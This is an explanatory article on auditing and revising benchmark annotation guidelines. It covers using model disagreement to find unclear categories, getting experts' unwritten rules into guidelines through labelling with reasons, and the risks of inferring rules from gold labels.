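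People still have to check the results. The five models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor warnings. Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to sort through the 272 findings that matched no expert correction and identify 24 strong candidates, which described five distinct problems.

### A procedure for benchmark builders

For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers about annotation. They identify five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. These can look alike in the labels but often need different remedies. The four-way rule has no separate categories for items that nobody could label or items on which reasonable people differ, so the procedure below adds them.

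1. Write down what the labels are for, and set aside held-out items before changing anything. The stated purpose gives reviewers a basis for judging whether a gap matters. Held-out testing is well established, but nobody has measured how much a written purpose improves an audit.
2. Ask at least two different models to label a development sample using only the guideline, then screen the categories and locate the confusions. Tai and Li tested this on two guidelines. When they repeated the screening with just 20 documents per category, the main findings reappeared in at least 96% of 200 random draws.
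3. Have two people separately review five to ten items per confusion. They should apply the guideline before seeing the gold label or the model's answer, then choose one of the four causes, "not enough information" or "reasonable people differ". Tai and Li tested the four-way rule, but the separate reviews and the two extra options are untested additions to it.
4. Check a random sample of items on which the models and the gold label agree. The Koç University protest project found errors in a similar way.
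5. Correct wrong gold labels through independent review, as the lexicographers did for word senses. Refer new substantive decisions to the experts, and reword only the guideline defects, one entry at a time.
6. Test each revision on the held-out items with every model that will use the guideline. The joint-credit rule shows why one model isn't enough. If a revision changes what a category means, relabel the affected items first, because the old gold labels would penalise a model for following the new rule.
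7. Give the original and revised guidelines to fresh annotators who see only the written text. Nobody has done this for Tai and Li's revisions.

#### Testing the guideline on fresh annotators

Projects usually test a revised guideline on the people who helped write it. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends that the same experts annotate again after each revision until their agreement is high enough. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two annotators, both co-authors, discussed their disagreements and updated the guideline between batches. They chose the same error category for 63% of items in the first batch and 76% in the third. The paper takes this as a sign that annotators can apply the scheme effectively, but the discussions may explain part of the rise, as with GameTox.

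The fresh annotators should know the subject but have no contact with the original team. A random half would receive the old guideline and the rest the new one, and everyone would label the same items. They couldn't ask questions, but they could mark an item "the guideline doesn't settle this". Nakamura and colleagues' experiment with crowd workers is the closest existing test.

Such a test needs more items than most pilot rounds. Suppose two annotators disagree on 30% of items under the old guideline, and the team hopes to reduce this to 20%. If each version had its own random set of items, the number needed per version for an 80% chance of detecting the change would be:

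2.8² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 290

Using the same items for both versions should reduce this number, as should including more items near the revised boundary. Each version also needs several annotators, since one careless annotator could hide a real improvement.

As well as checking whether the newcomers agree with one another, the team should compare the newcomers' answers with labels from experts who know the benchmark's purpose and haven't seen those answers. If the newcomers agree with one another but not with the experts, the new text is clear but conveys the wrong rule. If they match the experts except on items they mark as unsettled, those items show where the guideline still needs a decision.

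## Getting experts' unwritten rules into the guideline

When an audit finds a gap that only experts can fill, someone has to find out how the experts would decide and write that down. This is easier for unwritten rules than for recognition skills. Researchers have tried questioning experts, having them label difficult cases, and having a language model infer the rules from experts' past behaviour or from gold labels.

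### Finding cases worth an expert's time

Experts can't review everything, so a project needs a cheaper way to find unclear cases. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) used crowdworkers without a detailed guideline and treated disagreement between them as a sign that a concept was ambiguous. It then grouped related items so that researchers could decide later which groups belonged in a category. In a protest project, for example, lone protesters might form one group, which researchers could label with a single decision. The same groups could serve several definitions of a category, but collecting them cost more than ordinary crowdsourcing.

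He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used six language models from different companies instead of a crowd. They studied transcripts of online maths tutoring for pupils aged about 9 to 18. Two experts, both experienced maths teachers with doctorates, were writing a guideline for labelling each tutor utterance (a chat message or spoken turn). The guideline had 29 categories, such as giving a hint or prompting a correction, plus "none". The models used its first version to label 6,595 utterances that the experts hadn't seen.

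A measure called normalised vote entropy then identified the disputed utterances:

disagreement = −(sum of p × log₂ p over the chosen labels) / log₂ 6

Here p is the share of the six models that chose a label. If the models split 3–3, each label has a share of 0.5, so the top of the fraction is 1. Since log₂ 6 is about 2.585, the score is 0.39.

| How the six models voted | Disagreement score |
|---|---|
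| All for one label | 0 |
| 5–1 | 0.25 |
| 3–3 | 0.39 |
| 4–1–1 | 0.48 |
| 2–2–2 | 0.61 |
| Six different labels | 1 |

The score depends on both how many labels the models chose and how evenly they split, so a 4–1–1 vote ranks above a 3–3 vote even though four of the six models agree. A team looking for a missing boundary between two categories might want to check the 3–3 splits separately.

Average disagreement was among the highest for the categories "revoicing" and "restating", which sound almost interchangeable to an outsider, and lowest for telling a student that an answer is correct. In an early check with three models, accuracy fell as disagreement rose, so disagreement was a useful sign of difficulty. But even in the ten categories with the least disagreement, the models' weighted F1 was only 0.66. They probably agreed on many wrong answers, which a search for disagreements would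 miss.

### Three ways to ask

He and colleagues compared three ways of using the experts' time. In each, a language model called GPT-5.6 Sol did the rewriting.

- **Editing:** the model proposed new wording based on the disputed utterances, and the experts accepted, changed or rejected it.
- **Answering questions:** the model turned the disputes into six questions per category, such as what must be present and where a neighbouring category begins. The experts answered without seeing the utterances, and the model used their answers to revise the guideline.
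- **Labelling with reasons:** the experts saw disputed utterances in context but not the models' answers. They chose a label for each and explained why, and the model revised the guideline from their explanations.

Each expert worked on six categories per method, which meant answering 36 questions or labelling 60 utterances. The six models then used each revised guideline to label 4,032 other utterances whose labels the experts had already agreed on. Accuracy is the average over eight ways of combining the models' answers, such as a majority vote.

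| Guideline | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by the model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Best version with expert editing | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Best version with questions and answers | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Revised from labels and reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Refined by the experts over six months | About 300 hours, including labelling | 57.8% |

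Using labels and reasons together gave the best result, with about 290 more correct answers than the guideline the experts had refined themselves. The improvement was largest where the models had disagreed most. In the ten most disputed categories, weighted F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.57, compared with 0.43 for the experts' final guideline.

Without expert labels, the model did not improve the guideline. In an earlier trial on 586 utterances, three ways of revising it scored between 48.7% and 51.5%, below the initial version's 55.0%. A model can detect that the guideline doesn't separate two categories, but it can't reliably infer how the experts would separate them.

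A mistake in the prompt may partly explain the poor result for editing. The guideline lists "near hits", which almost qualify for a category, and "near misses", which only just qualify. The prompt for proposing revisions, as printed in the paper, reverses these definitions, so that near hits belong in the category and near misses don't. The experts could correct this in the 12 entries they reviewed, but the model's unreviewed entries may have contained misleading examples.

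### Why judging cases may reveal more than stating rules

A specific case can remind an expert of an exception that a general question wouldn't bring to mind. A teacher who is asked how a hint differs from an explanation might say that a hint leaves the student some work to do. If she then sees a message that explains half the method and leaves the rest to the student, she has to decide which part matters more. If she labels the message an explanation, her definition of a hint needs an exception.

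The experts' own ratings fit this account, though there were only two experts. On a seven-point scale, they gave labelling an average of 7 for letting them express what they already knew, compared with 5.5 for answering questions. They also rated labelling much lower for mental effort, at 3.5 compared with 7. Questions scored higher for helping them notice new distinctions, so a team still working out its categories might benefit more from questions.

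Some of the advantage may have come from other differences between the methods. Experts who labelled utterances could choose any category, and their reasons led to revisions of 24 entries. The question-and-answer version scored 58.0% when the model revised only the 12 entries the questions were about, and 60.5% when it also revised others mentioned in the answers, for a total of 25. Covering more categories therefore helped, but it can't explain the remaining 4.4-point gap.

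Labelling also gave the model examples that an expert had already put in the right category. In the question-and-answer versions, the model had to work out from general answers where each disputed utterance belonged. Since models readily copy the labels of similar examples, the labelled examples may have helped more than the reasons. The study did not test labels without reasons, which would have helped show how much each contributed.

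Finally, both experts did the labelling a week or more after spending about three hours answering questions. They swapped categories between the two tasks, which reduced the benefit of practice. But one wrote that their understanding of the categories had grown and the quality of their responses had changed as they worked.

### Could three hours replace six months?

He et al. conclude that their approach can shorten months of revision to days. The experiment doesn't show this, because the experts had already spent those months on the project and finished their final guideline before the experiment began. Their reasons could therefore draw on everything they had learned.

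They probably couldn't have given the same reasons in January. They initially disagreed on 336 (41%) of the first 825 utterances they labelled. They had to settle many boundaries through discussion, and some of the rules they later explained may not have existed at the start. The experiment gives stronger evidence that labelling cases can extract rules from experienced annotators than that it can replace the work of developing those rules. He and colleagues warn that faster revision could leave experts less time to learn from the data.

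The same two experts also produced the labels used for scoring. The model that revised the guideline never saw those labels, but the experts had discussed the utterances and agreed on answers. If they shared an idiosyncratic view of what counts as a hint, their reasons would carry it into the guideline, and accuracy would rise because the labels reflected the same view. A better test would be to recruit outside tutoring experts, give them only the January guideline, and ask them to label the same disputed cases with reasons. If a guideline revised using their reasons also beat the six-month version, the claim about saving time would be much stronger.

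Even so, less than three hours of each expert's time turned the January guideline into one that scored seven points higher than the version the experts had refined for six months. The experts may have left useful rules unwritten, or they may have written the rules in a form that suits people better than models. For example, a model may need a definition to spell out exceptions that a teacher would understand from classroom experience.

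Two further tests would help separate these explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol could reorganise the experts' final guideline without adding new rules, which would show how much the format matters. New human annotators could apply both guidelines. If they did better with the version based on labels and reasons, missing rules would be a likely cause. If only models did better with it, the wording would probably matter more.

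### Inferring rules from what experts do

Experts' past work may also contain rules they never thought to mention. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could find these rules. It used conversations in which a pupil makes a maths mistake, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. GPT-4o read 320 of these conversations and wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow.

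The main comparison was with a three-step framework that Wang, Zhang and colleagues had developed from interviews with four expert tutors. The tutor identifies the type of error, chooses a strategy and decides on its purpose. GPT-4o also wrote a set of steps without seeing any conversations.

In one experiment, GPT-4o used each set of steps to answer pupils' mistakes in 122 new conversations. In another, people with no experience of tutoring maths read one set of steps, or none, and then replied to five mistakes each. The final sample had 456 people in five groups. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 on how useful and caring it was, and in the first experiment also on how human it sounded.

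| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: gap behind the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Steps from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Steps written without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Steps inferred from conversations | 0.72 | −0.09 |

Novices who used the inferred steps scored about as well as the experts, although the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.78 to 0.61. They scored significantly higher, in the statistical sense, than novices who used the interview-based steps.

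That advantage was mainly in caring, with no clear difference in usefulness. The second inferred step tells tutors to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, and around 60% of the replies from this group opened with a phrase like "Good try". The interview-based framework includes encouragement only as one option in long lists. It was designed to describe tutors' decisions and may be harder for a beginner to use. When GPT-4o had to fit its inferred rules into three steps, the novices' gap was 0.46, almost the same as with the interview-based framework. The experiment therefore shows that one set of instructions worked better than another, a weaker result than the paper's title suggests.

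#### Are these the rules the experts use?

A rule can lead to good replies without being the rule that experts follow. GPT-4o's replies based on the inferred steps scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' real replies to the same mistakes. If the steps captured how the experts worked, we would expect GPT-4o's replies to resemble theirs, including their weaknesses. Cho and colleagues measured how good the replies were, but not how closely they matched the experts' replies.

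General tips on correcting students, taken from a college website, also scored about the same overall as the inferred steps, although the inferred steps scored higher on usefulness. The conversations did help, since GPT-4o's results were poor and unstable when it had seen only one to three of them, then improved and levelled off with more. Ratings by eight experienced tutors correlated fairly well with GPT-4o's scores (0.71). These checks suggest that the advice is good, but they don't show that it describes how the experts think.

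The same problem arises when a model infers rules from gold labels. Suppose annotators labelled every lone protester with a placard "protest" and every lone person without one "not protest". The rule could be that a lone protester needs a placard, or that the person must express a political demand in public. Both rules fit the labels if everyone who expressed a demand also had a placard.

The two rules lead to different labels for a man who shouts demands outside a ministry without a placard. The team could collect such cases and ask the experts to label them before showing them either rule. These labels would be better evidence than the experts' opinions on which rule sounds right, because people may accept a plausible explanation for decisions they made on other grounds, or reject a rule they follow without noticing.

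Some projects may only need a rule that predicts the labels well and that the experts are willing to adopt for future labelling, even if it doesn't explain their past decisions. In that case, some of the old gold labels may conflict with the rule and need checking.

### Revising guidelines automatically from gold labels

Getting rules from gold labels takes less work because experts have already done the labelling. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that projects train new annotators by correcting their practice labels. They argue that the need for this training shows the guideline is incomplete. The corrections that people would remember have to be written down for a model.

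The study used the NCBI Disease Corpus, a collection of research abstracts in which experts marked disease names. GPT-4o labelled five abstracts, compared its answers with the experts' labels, and rewrote the guideline to address the differences. In a separate version, a human expert revised the guideline using GPT-4o's reports. An answer counted as correct only if both the exact words and the category matched.

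| Instructions for GPT-4o | F1 |
|---|---|
| Short prompt | 0.36 |
| Original guideline | 0.46 |
| Guideline revised automatically | 0.50 |
| Guideline revised by a human expert | 0.58 |

The expert's revision was much better overall, but F1 on phrases that name several diseases at once fell from 0.42 with the original guideline to 0.07. These figures are uncertain because there were few such phrases, but the drop shows why a revision needs testing on every category.

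Newer models gained more from the original guideline and less from revising it. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) used software that turns the most common mismatch into an if-then rule. They revised the guideline using ten abstracts and tested it on 100 others. On the NCBI corpus, GPT-5's F1 was 0.46 with a short prompt, 0.73 with the original guideline and 0.76 with the revised one. Across three collections and three models, revision added only about 0.01 to 0.05 to F1, and several of these gains could be due to chance.

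One of their rules reduced one kind of error but caused a new one. GPT-5 had overlooked conditions that appeared in lists, such as "microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature". After the software added a rule to mark each condition in such a list, these misses fell from seven to one in the ten abstracts used for revision. But GPT-5 then marked "copper accumulation" in a description of another disorder, although the gold labels left that phrase unmarked.

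The guideline doesn't make clear why that answer is wrong, since the 2025 study lists "iron overload" among the terms that annotators did mark. The annotators had used two medical vocabularies to decide what counted as a disease, and perhaps only one of the two phrases matched an entry. If so, a grammar rule can't replace the vocabularies, and it would be better to give them to the model.

#### When the gold labels are wrong

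Revising a guideline on the assumption that the gold labels are correct can turn a labelling mistake into a rule. In the lists example, seven missed mentions were enough to trigger a change, so seven similar mistakes by one annotator could have done the same. Held-out labels by that annotator might not expose the problem.

Outdated conventions carry a similar risk. "APC" (adenomatous polyposis coli) can mean a disease or its associated gene. The NCBI corpus labels "APC" as a disease name even in phrases such as "APC gene". In the 2025 study, Kim and colleagues suggest that experts labelling the corpus today would probably treat such terms as genes. A rule that preserves the old choice is right for someone reproducing the corpus, but it could mislead a team building a new one.

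As a safeguard in their audit, Tai and Li decide whether a defect can be repaired before they change any text. Software could still draft the wording once an expert has checked the cases behind it. According to the 2026 study, there is no standard way to check the quality of a guideline itself, such as by looking for rules that are too broad.

### What to do about recognition skills

Even with the best tutoring guideline, the models disagreed with the experts on 35% of utterances. Model mistakes and faulty transcripts explain some of this. Scoring also counted only one label per utterance, although the experts had approved more than one for 6.1% of utterances. Some of the disagreement may also come from the experts' skill at recognising, for example, whether a tutor's question is meant to test a pupil's understanding or steer the pupil towards the answer. The study doesn't show how much.

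Worked examples are the most direct way to teach such a skill, especially pairs that look alike but have different labels. For photographs of the retina, a guideline could show microaneurysms next to marks on the image that resemble them, and point out the difference. Examples may not be enough, so new annotators should also practise on other images and receive corrections. If their labels still don't match the specialists' on images they haven't seen, the guideline hasn't taught the skill.

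A project can also send hard cases to experts. Suppose models label 10,000 items and disagree on 1,500. If they are right on 90% of the items they agree on and 50% of the rest, their overall accuracy is 84%. If experts then relabel the 1,500 disputed items with 95% accuracy, overall accuracy rises to about 91%. This would take 70 hours at the pace of the tutoring experts, who took 2.8 minutes per utterance, including the written reason. Of the 925 remaining errors, 850 would be on items the models agreed on, so the experts should also check a sample of those.

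If neither examples nor practice lets outsiders match the experts, the benchmark's builders should document that the labels depend on a skill the guideline can't convey. They can also mark the affected items and report scores on them separately. A low score on these items would be a reason to train a model on more expert labels or keep an expert involved, since rewriting the guideline again would probably not help.
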